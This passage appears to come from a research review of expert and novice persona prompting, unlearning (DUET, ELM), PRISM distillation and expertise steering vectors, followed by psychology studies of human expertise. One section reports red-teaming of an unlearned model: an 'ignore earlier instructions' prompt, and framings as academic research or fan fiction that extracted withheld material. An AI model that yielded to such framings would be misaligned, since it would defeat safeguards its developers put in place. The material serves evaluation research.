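| Original with the teacher's prompt | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| Refusal training | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| DUET, prompt "Do not answer any question" | 25.6 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| DUET, prompt "Shorten your answer" | 27.6 | 83.5 | 61.5 |

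The last row is the kind of control that ELM lacked. "Shorten your answer" concerns only style, yet training on it produced just over a third of DUET's drop on Harry Potter, and about an eighth on the benchmark's original 100 questions. A measure based on overlapping words can fall when an answer's style changes but its facts stay the same, so some of the apparent forgetting in such tests may be a change in style. Most of DUET's drop did depend on what the prompt told the teacher to withhold.

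On WMDP's weapons-related questions, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4% in biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% in cybersecurity, using samples of 500 questions. MMLU rose slightly, from 58.1% to about 60.6%. RMU, which uses a fixed random target, reached 31.9% and 26.9%, with MMLU between 57% and 58%. ELM's results for the same model were almost identical to DUET's. DUET's instruction to refuse, which doesn't describe a novice, therefore lowered the WMDP scores about as much as ELM's contrast between an expert and a novice.

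"Do not reveal this" and "you are a novice" still set different targets. A teacher told to refuse has to recognise the subject, and can then give the same reply to every question. A novice in biology should still know that viruses cause flu, should miss harder questions, and will sometimes be confidently wrong. To imitate a novice, the teacher would need information about what beginners know. Refusal is also safer to train, since Zhong and colleagues want to avoid a model that invents false answers. Even their Harry Potter prompt, which has the teacher pretend ignorance, made words such as "None" and "Unfortunately" the student's most likely first words.

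The refusal target contains very little information about the subject. When Zhong and colleagues matched only the teacher's single most likely token, the overlap on Harry Potter still fell to 5.7%, although this damaged other answers more. One number per question is unlikely to erase the contents of seven novels. DUET also trains exactly the position where a model usually gives the letter in a multiple-choice test, so a model can score low on WMDP without losing the facts behind the answer.

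DUET resisted one kind of hostile prompt but not another. Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions undid the teacher's prompt almost completely, raising the overlap from 4.5% to 37.6%, but barely affected DUET, which went from 6.0% to 7.3%. This is a weak attack on DUET, which has no earlier instruction to ignore. When Zhong and colleagues presented the questions as academic research or as material for fan fiction, the DUET model gave the information away in 35.6% of attempts. They acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether a model has forgotten something or is only withholding it. Their result suggests that the DUET model is only withholding at least a good part of the Harry Potter material.

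### What expert personas changed

Unlike DLMA and DUET, PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling) uses prompts that mention expertise. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured how such prompts affected six models before they built PRISM. They used twelve personas. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and four described a behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor. Each came in three lengths, from a single sentence such as "You are a mathematician" to about 150 tokens of credentials and working habits.

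On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the five-token version and 66.3% with the long one. Scoring uses only the model's ranking of the answer letters, so badly formatted replies cannot explain the fall. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this directly.

One of their results suggests that the test format was also involved. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt for two groups of MMLU subjects described a helpful assistant instead of an expert. Accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below chance, while accuracy in the group called "other" fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. It is hard to see how the same prompt could erase the model's knowledge of sociology but not of medicine, so it more likely disrupted how the model ranked the answer letters in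 some of the tests.

Results on open-ended questions were more mixed. MT-Bench contains 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, and a language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. They also raised scores for writing and role-play, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities, and 0.10 for mathematics. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematician persona, it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes, and its grade dropped from 9 to 1.5.

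These differences are uncertain because each category has only ten questions. In the main results table for Qwen2.5-7B, apparently the same model, the matching expert raised the extraction score by only 0.20, and the scores have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5. The average gain on extraction across all twelve personas was 0.55, so expertise in extraction probably wasn't what helped. The 0.60 gain for science and engineering does appear in the table, and there the matching expert did better than the average persona.

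According to Hu and colleagues, the persona produces the gain in science by leading the model to use a structured format that the grading model scores higher, not by adding knowledge. Their writing example fits this explanation, since the persona's version of an email to a supervisor had a subject line and a numbered list of requests, and the grade rose from 7 to 9.

A safety monitor persona had the largest effect. It raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get round a model's safety training. In two models that had learned to reason step by step from another model's output, every persona improved the same three categories whatever its subject, and an expert matched to the category had no clear advantage. If a roleplay storyteller improves coding as much as a software engineer does, labelling a persona an "expert" has little effect.

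### How PRISM selects and distils

PRISM is an attempt to keep the gains from personas without the losses. It has five stages:

1. The model writes questions that would suit each of the twelve personas.
2. It answers each question once with the long version of the matching persona and once without.
3. It compares the two answers, twice, with their order reversed the second time. The persona's answer wins only if the model picks it both times.
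4. A small classifier, the gate, learns to predict from the model's early activations whether a question is one where the persona would win.
5. A low-rank adapter learns to reproduce, without the persona, the next-token probabilities that the model gave with it. Only the winning answers serve as training examples for this.

When someone uses the finished system, the gate either switches the adapter on or leaves the original model unchanged. The last stage trains toward the expert-prompted distribution itself, not a ratio. The method uses a comparison only to choose the examples, and it compares the model with a persona to the model without one, not to a model prompted as a novice. Hu and colleagues say the process uses no outside models or data, although Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the personas. The training set for Qwen2.5-7B had only 600 questions, and the answer given with the persona had won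 the comparison on 282 of them.

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 → 7.76 | 71.7 → 71.7 | 60.3 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 → 8.99 | 59.8 → 59.8 | 85.5 → 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 → 7.76 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 52.9 → 52.9 |

The gains are modest, but prompting with the matching expert did worse on MT-Bench for all three models and cut Mistral-7B's score to 7.16. On the two reasoning models, the gate sent at least 97% of questions to the original model, so very little changed.

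### Does the self-check select knowledge or format?

In PRISM, the same model writes the answers and chooses among them. Hu and colleagues first had the model grade each answer separately from 1 to 10, but found that this check failed. Mistral-7B chose the answer it wrote as a mathematician in 68 of 100 comparisons, yet when an outside model did the grading, the same persona lowered Mistral-7B's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues concluded that the self-judging model was rewarding long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong.

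Their remedy was to compare the answers side by side in both orders, which removes any preference for whichever answer comes first. But a judge biased toward longer answers can still pick the longer one both times.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues give a reason to think the remedy could even make things worse. They rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, and had four models judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge saw both answers together, compared with 9% when it scored them one at a time. They too ran each comparison in both orders. Their figures don't translate directly into an error rate for PRISM, which requires the persona to win both times and otherwise keeps the original answer. Newer judges still favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling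 the length of an answer to a set of medical questions was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking.

Plausible wrong answers can mislead a self-judge, as format can. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, without letting it write out its reasoning. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. The wrong answers it approved had become more plausible. They had also become shorter, so wordiness was not the cause.

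The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it worked through the problem with the proposed answer in front of it, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. PRISM could use the second procedure for questions with a definite answer, though not for emails. Inflation is probably a smaller risk for PRISM than in Zhou's experiment, because PRISM selects only once and its models are usually right to begin with. Zhou found no inflation on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where the model started at 89%.

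Self-selection is further limited on plain facts, because a model that never learned a date cannot recognise the right one by comparing two guesses. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found no benefit from self-checking on trivia questions and gives this explanation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) partly disagrees. In its experiments with invented facts, models could check a fact better than they could produce it, but only when their exposure to it in training fell within a certain range. Self-selection might therefore help a model produce facts it has half learned, but not facts it never learned.

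Hu and colleagues address worries about accuracy with the gate, which sends only about 6% of MMLU questions to the adapter, compared with 73 to 78% of harmful requests. MMLU scores don't change, and users are protected from the persona's mistakes on such questions. But Hu and colleagues trained the gate on the same self-judge's verdicts, and its final accuracy was only 68.8%. A steady MMLU score is also almost no evidence of what the adapter learned, because the original model answers the other 94% of the questions.

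The mathematics scores are better evidence that the selection filtered out bad answers. On Mistral-7B, the trained system scored 9.25, slightly above the original model's 9.05 and far above the mathematician prompt's 6.10. An adapter trained on many mistakes like the one about the dice would have done worse, provided the gate sent it a fair share of the questions.

Hu and colleagues also trained a version without the gate, which makes it easier to judge whether the adapter learned any facts. On Qwen2.5-7B, this version lowered the MMLU score from 71.7% to 67.4%, below the 69.0% that the model scored with expert prompts. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the score hardly changed, so those models barely needed the gate. Training on self-selected expert answers did not raise the score of any of the three models.

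## Steering with an expertise direction, and which occupations it favours

A steering vector changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights as training on a persona does, so researchers can strengthen or weaken one direction and compare the answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this for expertise in three small open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) to find out whether a user's gender, race or income affects the model's estimate of their competence, even when its answers look unbiased. Their vector therefore represents the user's expertise, while ELM's prefixes describe the supposed writer, so results about one may not hold for the other.

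### Building the vector

Fuentes and Mueller wrote two sets of sentences by hand. The expert set contains sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the novice set contains sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". None of them names a profession. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens. The expertise vector e is the difference between the averages of the two sets:

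e = mean(expert sentences) − mean(novice sentences)

To score a new prompt C, they took the activations h at its last token and projected them onto e:

E(C) = h · e / |e|

The expertise score E rises as the activations move in the direction from the novice sentences to the expert ones. Only differences in E within the same model are meaningful. On a set of résumés, E averaged about 35 in Gemma-2-2B, 67 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.16 in Llama-3-8B, probably because the models' activations differ in scale. To steer a model, Fuentes and Mueller added a multiple of the expertise direction e to the activations at a middle layer.

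A difference of averages picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets. The expert sentence above is also more confident than the novice one, and it describes a long past rather than a beginning. The vector can also depend on which sentences are chosen. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely in tests on Llama-2-7B. Even with 250 examples, steering moved about a third of test cases in the wrong direction.

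### Effects on answers and hiring decisions

The main test used 2,000 questions, 100 for each of 20 common American occupations. GPT-5 wrote the questions to resemble what people in those jobs might ask. Steering towards e raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away from e lowered it. The size of the change varied with the occupation.

Reading level here is the average of two formulas. The Flesch–Kincaid grade is 0.39 times the words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the syllables per word, minus 15.59. The Dale–Chall score depends mostly on the share of words that fourth-graders don't usually know. Neither formula measures whether an answer is correct. "The capsid, a protein shell, encloses the viral genome" has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 7.6, while the false version with "phospholipid" in place of "protein" has a grade of 10.2. The result therefore shows that e affects register,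 but doesn't show whether it affects content.

One example suggests that steering towards the expert didn't improve the content. A user who claimed to be a developer asked what to include in a first pull request (a proposal to change a shared program). When steered towards the novice, Llama-3-8B began with a definition that would suit a beginner: "A pull request is a way to propose changes to a project." When steered towards the expert, it wrote that the request "showcases your skills, dedication, and ability to work collaboratively with others". This answer has longer words, but a developer would get more from the unsteered one, which advised picking a small issue that is easy to review.

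Fuentes and Mueller also gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, each under four names that suggested different combinations of race and gender, and asked whether to hire the candidate. The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers.

| Model | Steered towards novice | Unsteered | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
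| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

A job candidate is neither the user nor the writer, so this is some evidence that the direction represents competence in general. However, the vector may just make "Yes" more likely, since the expert sentences sound more positive. Asking whether to reject the candidate would separate the two explanations, because steering towards expertise should produce more "No" answers if the direction represents competence.

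The unsteered decisions fit the competence explanation poorly. In the Gemma models, accepted candidates had only slightly higher expertise scores than rejected ones (67.5 against 67.1 in Gemma-2-9B). In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates scored slightly higher, even though steering towards expertise made that model hire more people. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on traits such as adaptability and teamwork. They also built vectors for those traits, and most of the work-related vectors pointed in similar directions. In Gemma-2-2B, a creativity vector separated accepted from rejected candidates about as well as the expertise vector did. So e may partly measure a general impression of a good employee.

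### Relevant competence and social standing

To test whether E follows relevant competence, Fuentes and Mueller added a sentence to each question giving the user's profession, either the one the question came from or one from an unrelated field. The matching profession produced the higher score in nearly all of the 20 occupations, so the score doesn't depend on the job title alone. A carpenter asking about joints scored higher than, say, an accountant.

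Continuity of topic might also affect the score, since "I am a carpenter" fits naturally after a question about wood. The sentence "My neighbour is a carpenter" would keep the topic but remove the speaker's expertise. Two other comparisons avoid this problem because they don't mention the topic. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college in every model except Gemma-2-2B.

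A second vector, built from résumés, represents relevance more directly. Fuentes and Mueller paired each of 20 résumés with one from a different field, put the same job description before both, and subtracted the average activations. Steering Llama-3-8B with this vector moved its hiring rate between 2.7% and 100%. Unlike most of the work-related vectors, the résumé vector was not very similar to e. This might mean the models represent "suited to this job" separately from "says they know a lot", but the two vectors also came from different places in the network, which would lower their similarity anyway.

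Whether the score favours prestigious occupations is unknown. Fuentes and Mueller mention prestige only in a footnote, as a reason why a software question might score higher than a design question whoever asks it. They chose their 20 occupations for being common and did not rank them by prestige. The score plausibly could favour prestigious jobs, because language models have long picked up the prestige of jobs from text. In *The presence of occupational structure in online texts*, Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas (2020) found that the arrangement of occupations in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) resembles the prestige scales used by sociologists. In *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, Libovický (2023) found that embeddings of whole sentences clearly separate high- and low-prestige jobs. According to *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in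 Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), an occupation alone also activates representations of gender and race that correlate with workforce statistics, and these influence the career advice that models give.

Fuentes and Mueller's closest test of social standing compares users who describe themselves as "high income" and "low income". In Gemma-2-9B, low-income users had high expertise scores, the opposite of what a bias towards status would produce. Yet the instruction-tuned models gave high-income users more complex answers in most occupations. The score and the reading level therefore apparently moved in opposite directions in Gemma-2-9B, so something other than e must also affect how simply the model writes. For example, a model might associate "low income" with public advice leaflets, which use plain language for everyone.

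The results for race and gender are unclear. The text describes some differences, such as higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users in Gemma-2-2B, but the caption to the same results reports no significant differences. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender in any model.

A better test of prestige would use questions that the lower-status worker can answer better. For example, a question about getting blood out of a hospital floor could end with "I am a cleaner" or "I am a surgeon". The cleaner should score higher if E follows relevant competence, and the surgeon should score higher if it follows prestige.

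### From the user to the writer

Writing for an expert and writing as an expert can require opposite styles. A virologist explaining a vaccine to a worried parent is an expert writing for a novice, and should use plain words. ELM's expert prefix concerns the writer's expertise, while e concerns the reader's. Steering with e raised the reading level because people adjust their language to what they think their audience knows, and models learn from their writing. An expert persona might also raise the reading level, but for a different reason.

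Some of the representation may still be shared. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters, and sometimes themselves, to Qwen3-32B. The model represented traits such as "analytical" or "curious" similarly whether they belonged to the user, the assistant or a third person. Expertise was not among the traits, but if it works similarly, a vector built from users' sentences could also apply to a writer.

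In the same experiments, when the conversation moved on to the next character, the previous character's trait could still be read from the activations, but along directions nearly unrelated to the earlier ones. A vector measured while the user describes themselves may therefore be the wrong one by the time the model is writing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, also found that 13 of 25 open models represented text distinctly when it appeared in the assistant's message rather than the user's, even though the text was identical. This difference could be added to an unchanged expertise direction, or the expertise direction itself could change. Comparing e with a vector built from ELM's two prefixes, in the same model and layer, would help to show which happens.

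Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, tested whether vectors derived from questions that people in a given role might ask can improve a model's answers. They built vectors for 29 roles, mostly professions, and added them to seven models during MMLU questions. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the doctor vector raised accuracy in medicine from 62% to about 65%. The mathematician vector raised accuracy in mathematics from 24%, roughly chance, to 30%, but so did the electronics technician vector. The psychologist vector did not improve accuracy in psychology. The researchers chose the best layer and token position for each vector using the test questions themselves, so luck probably accounts for part of these gains. Of the vectors that improved accuracy in their role's own field, only 16% made the model talk in a way that another model recognised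 as that role.

### Does the score recognise people who know?

The recognition claim holds only if the ratio picks out authors who know their subject. The expertise score responds to what users say about themselves and to whether their stated job fits the question, so someone who falsely claimed to be a carpenter would get a carpenter's score. These are useful signs of knowledge when users tell the truth, but every user in the experiments was invented, and nobody tested what any of them knew.

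Evidence also suggests that a vector built from explicit claims would miss subtler signs of expertise. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that stated user attributes outright, then used them to predict what the model believed about users in natural conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on explicit statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.7, so the information was present, but training on explicit statements had produced the wrong directions. The attributes included education and gender, and the result may well extend to expertise, since a real virologist usually shows expertise through the question without mentioning years of study.

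The 2,000 questions could provide a fairer test. GPT-5 wrote a quarter of them for each of four career stages, from apprentices to people with 20 years in the job. Fuentes and Mueller averaged over these stages, but they could compute E for the bare questions and see whether E rises with experience. That would still measure agreement with GPT-5's idea of a veteran, so questions from real apprentices and veterans would be better.

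### Changing one word of a persona

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama 3.2 1B "You are a good student", replaced "good" with other adjectives, and measured the probability it gave the correct letter on about 14,000 MMLU questions. Four of the adjectives were positive, four were negative ("bad", "dull", "stupid" and "dumb"), and eight referred to race, nationality or colour. With the negative adjectives, the model gave the correct letter a probability 0.0027 lower on average than with the positive ones, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The difference is small, but it was statistically significant across so many questions.

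The number of answers that changed is more informative.

| First and second persona | Correct only with the first | Correct only with the second |
|---|---|---|
| good student, bad student | 272 | 245 |
| dumb student, bad student | 237 | 255 |
| good student, sharp student | 71 | 72 |

Replacing "good" with "bad" changed whether the model was right on 517 questions, but the changes nearly cancelled out. The model got 27 more questions right as the good student than as the bad one, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. Swapping "dumb" for "bad", which means nearly the same thing here, changed the result on almost as many questions. Sensitivity to wording therefore explains most of the changes better than imitation of weaker students does.

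To find where these changes arise, Poonia and Jain used activation patching. They ran the same question with two personas, copied one component's output from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong answer, and measured how far the correct letter recovered. The largest effects came from the early MLP layers (1 to 3), which process each token separately, and the middle attention layers (9 to 11), which move information between tokens. Patching the first MLP layer at the adjective alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every token. The early layers did not affect the output directly, so Poonia and Jain conclude that these layers turn the adjective into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then pass on to the answer. Results were similar in Llama 3.2 3B and in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, though Qwen involved some extra layers.

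The result for the first MLP layer is close to inevitable. The adjective is the only difference between the two prompts, so replacing what that layer computes from it is almost the same as replacing the word. The finding that middle layers carry the effect onwards is more informative, but it doesn't show whether they carry an estimate of the student's ability or some other association of the word.

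This experiment cannot test whether the model recognises expertise, because the prompt says whether the student is good or bad and includes no student writing to judge. It does suggest that a persona may contribute little to the ratio when the answer depends on knowledge. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.5 for the good student and 0.4973 for the bad one, the log-ratio is about 0.005. ELM inverts the ratio, here to bad student over good student, so an exponent of 500 would divide the correct letter's weight by about 15.

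## What human experts know and do differently

A language model learns about experts from text by and about experts and novices. The expert–novice ratio can therefore reflect only differences that appear in text. Psychologists have mostly studied expertise by watching people work, and their experiments help to show how much of that expertise text could contain.

### How physicists and students sort the same problems

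In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked each participant to group the problems by how he or she would solve them, without pencil and paper.

The two groups made almost the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average) but put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students most often paired problems that looked nothing alike. Six of the eight paired two problems that can be solved using conservation of energy, and six paired two that require Newton's second law.

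A second set of 20 problems varied the objects and the governing law separately, much as a two-by-two design for the ratio would vary register and truth. A student who had taken one course sorted the problems entirely by object. A professor sorted them by law and disagreed with the researchers on only one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted them by law but split those groups by object. Each result comes from one person, so the results illustrate the difference more than they prove it.

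Two of the problems mentioned energy but required conservation of momentum. The student put them in a pile he called "Conservation of Energy", which used the expert's term but got the physics wrong. A ratio that responds mainly to vocabulary would probably reward that label.

Chi and colleagues also gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they knew about problems of a given type. On inclined planes, one novice described the angle, the block and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and said when each applies. Both named conservation of energy, and only the surrounding sentences show that the expert offered it as a way to solve the problem, while the novice offered it as one more feature of the situation.

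In the last study, two physicists and two students with an A in mechanics thought aloud about how to approach each problem. One problem was to find the maximum compression of a spring after a block falls onto it. A physicist thought of conservation of energy on reading that the block was dropped from a height, and planned to equate the block's potential energy at the top with the spring's at the bottom. A student set the formula for the block's weight equal to the formula for the spring's force. That gives the point where the block could sit at rest, not the lowest point it reaches. If a 1-kilogram block falls one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the student's method gives about 1 centimetre and the energy method about 15. Both of the student's formulas are correct, so his mistake was in how he framed the problem.

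Later work found a less sharp contrast between experts and novices. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that experts relied mostly on principles, but that surface similarity clearly hurt their judgments too. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (Mason and Singh) repeated the sorting task with three whole classes and found a much wider spread of expertise among the beginners than Chi and colleagues had. If a model learned from real students' writing, its training data should therefore include work by many novices who reason from principles.

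### Chess positions, real and random

Chess measures skill more exactly than physics does, because chess players have ratings. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

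Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. All three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master lost his advantage. His general memory was apparently no better than anyone else's. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as a single item.

The random-position result, which textbooks repeated for years, was partly wrong. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments that used random positions. In 12 of them, the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest. The exception was the 1973 experiment, which had one player at each level. The advantage was roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength), compared with about five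 in real positions. Masters didn't gain it by guessing, since they put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Gobet and Simon attribute the advantage to the few familiar chunks that turn up by chance even on a random board, because masters know more chunks.

Experts outside chess also recall scrambled material from their field better than novices do. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found this advantage in 49 of 55 experiments, using material such as shuffled lines of computer code and random musical notes. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that went unpublished.

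Expertise therefore includes a large stock of small patterns as well as an understanding of the whole. The small patterns are probably the easier part for a language model to learn, because they resemble the short-range regularities that help it predict the next token. As a control for the expert–novice ratio, researchers could adapt the random board by shuffling the sentences of an expert's passage and computing the log-ratio again. If the ratio hardly fell, that would suggest it depends more on local wording than on the argument.

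### When experience brings accuracy

Physics problems and chess games have clear outcomes, so people who practise them soon find out when they were wrong. Many occupations lack this feedback. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that competence depends on the task as well as on the person's knowledge, traits, skills and strategies. He thought this explained why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied experts in static subjects such as physics found them impressive, while those who studied experts in human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, found them flawed.

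Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, came from opposite sides of that dispute but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn them. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn to notice them with experience. Public information is unlikely to predict a share price, because traders would already have acted on it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under certain conditions.

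According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau's review found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at detecting fraud. A prompt such as "You are an expert auditor" does not distinguish between the two tasks.

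Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients. Anyone reading his notes would have seen confident predictions with an excellent record of accuracy.

Experience and training can have different effects as well. *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) reviews predictions by professionals. According to Hambrick (1998), a summary of the chapter, professionals and graduate students both beat novices at some kinds of clinical assessment, but the professionals did no better than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs. Simple statistical formulas often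 predicted outcomes more accurately than the experts did.

Camerer and Johnson blamed part of this on configural rules, in which the meaning of one fact depends on another. In one of their examples, a woman hallucinated a raven next to her husband's head and said it reminded her of Poe's poem. A psychologist inferred that she had a fantasy of dying or leaving him, like Poe's Lenore. Such rules make good stories, and many are possible, since even six facts form 15 pairs. As Ganzach notes, researchers often argue that experts use these rules more than novices do. If so, some of the reasoning that makes a text sound expert may also make its conclusions less accurate.

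Long-range political forecasting is an extreme case. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, the specialists did beat undergraduates, but they barely beat a forecaster who gives each of three outcomes the same probability.

### What a perfect recogniser of experts would miss

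These findings limit the claim that the ratio favours true statements over false ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and experts choose the right one with probability p_E and novices with probability p_N. Suppose also that the model has learned both rates exactly. If we ignore differences in register, the log-ratio is log(p_E / p_N) for the right answer and log[(1 − p_E) / (1 − p_N)] for the wrong one. The table gives three invented cases.

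| Field | Experts right | Novices right | Log-ratio of right answer | Log-ratio of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, with good feedback | 90% | 60% | +0.41 | −1.39 |
| Unpredictable | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Experts share a mistake | 30% | 50% | −0.51 | +0.34 |

In the unpredictable field, a model could recognise every expert by their style and still learn nothing about which answer is right. Where experts share a mistake, the ratio favours the wrong answer. Even in the regular field, the two answers are only 1.8 apart, and in a long text the register of the writing can easily outweigh that difference.

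Kahneman and Klein describe a more encouraging result from a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they removed the clinicians' inconsistency in judging similar cases. A language model that has learned what experts typically say might also average out some of their individual lapses, but it would keep the errors that most of them share.

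### Misjudging novices and claiming too much

Experts are also unreliable judges of how novices will perform. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Pamela Hinds (1999) asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long a novice would need for a complex task. People with more expertise made worse predictions because they underestimated how hard the task would be for novices. Techniques meant to correct the error did not help. Hinds found the same result in a second study that varied people's expertise experimentally.

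People make similar errors when they guess what others know. In the four experiments of *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. The paper describes a person's own knowledge as a consistent source of error in such estimates. A simple formula treats the estimate as a weighted average of one's own experience and the other person's. If an expert needs 5 minutes for a task that takes novices 30, and gives her own experience a weight of 0.4, she will predict that novices need 20 minutes.

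Descriptions of beginners in textbooks, manuals and jokes mostly come from people who are no longer beginners. A model that relies on them may underestimate how much novices struggle, or expect only the mistakes that teachers remember. Questions that novices post themselves are better evidence, and a large model has probably read a lot of both kinds of text.

Believing oneself an expert can lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of which the researchers had invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who rated their own financial knowledge highly claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken this link. In the last study, the researchers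 raised some participants' opinion of their own geographical knowledge, and these participants then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist.

That manipulation is similar to an expert prompt, since "You are an expert in geography" adds confidence but no knowledge of geography. If a model has learned how self-described experts write, an expert prompt could make it more willing to explain a meaningless term. Asking the model to define invented terms would be an easy way to test this. In a two-by-two design, a fluent definition of a nonexistent protein would go in the cell for false answers with expert wording.

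### Which differences reach the page

The table sorts the differences by what they leave in a finished text.

| Difference | Trace in text |
|---|---|
| Concepts chosen | Names of principles and technical terms, which a novice can copy |
| Framing of the problem | Which principle the writer applies, and under what conditions |
| Perception | Usually only the resulting judgment |
| Practised skill | Sometimes the product, such as a recorded chess move |
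| Steps left out | A gap, which an ignorant answer may also contain |

Framing is the most useful of these for telling knowledge from style. In the spring problem, it separates a right answer from a wrong one, and the terms alone do not reveal it. Because framing is spread over several sentences, a token-by-token ratio may give it little weight compared with vocabulary.

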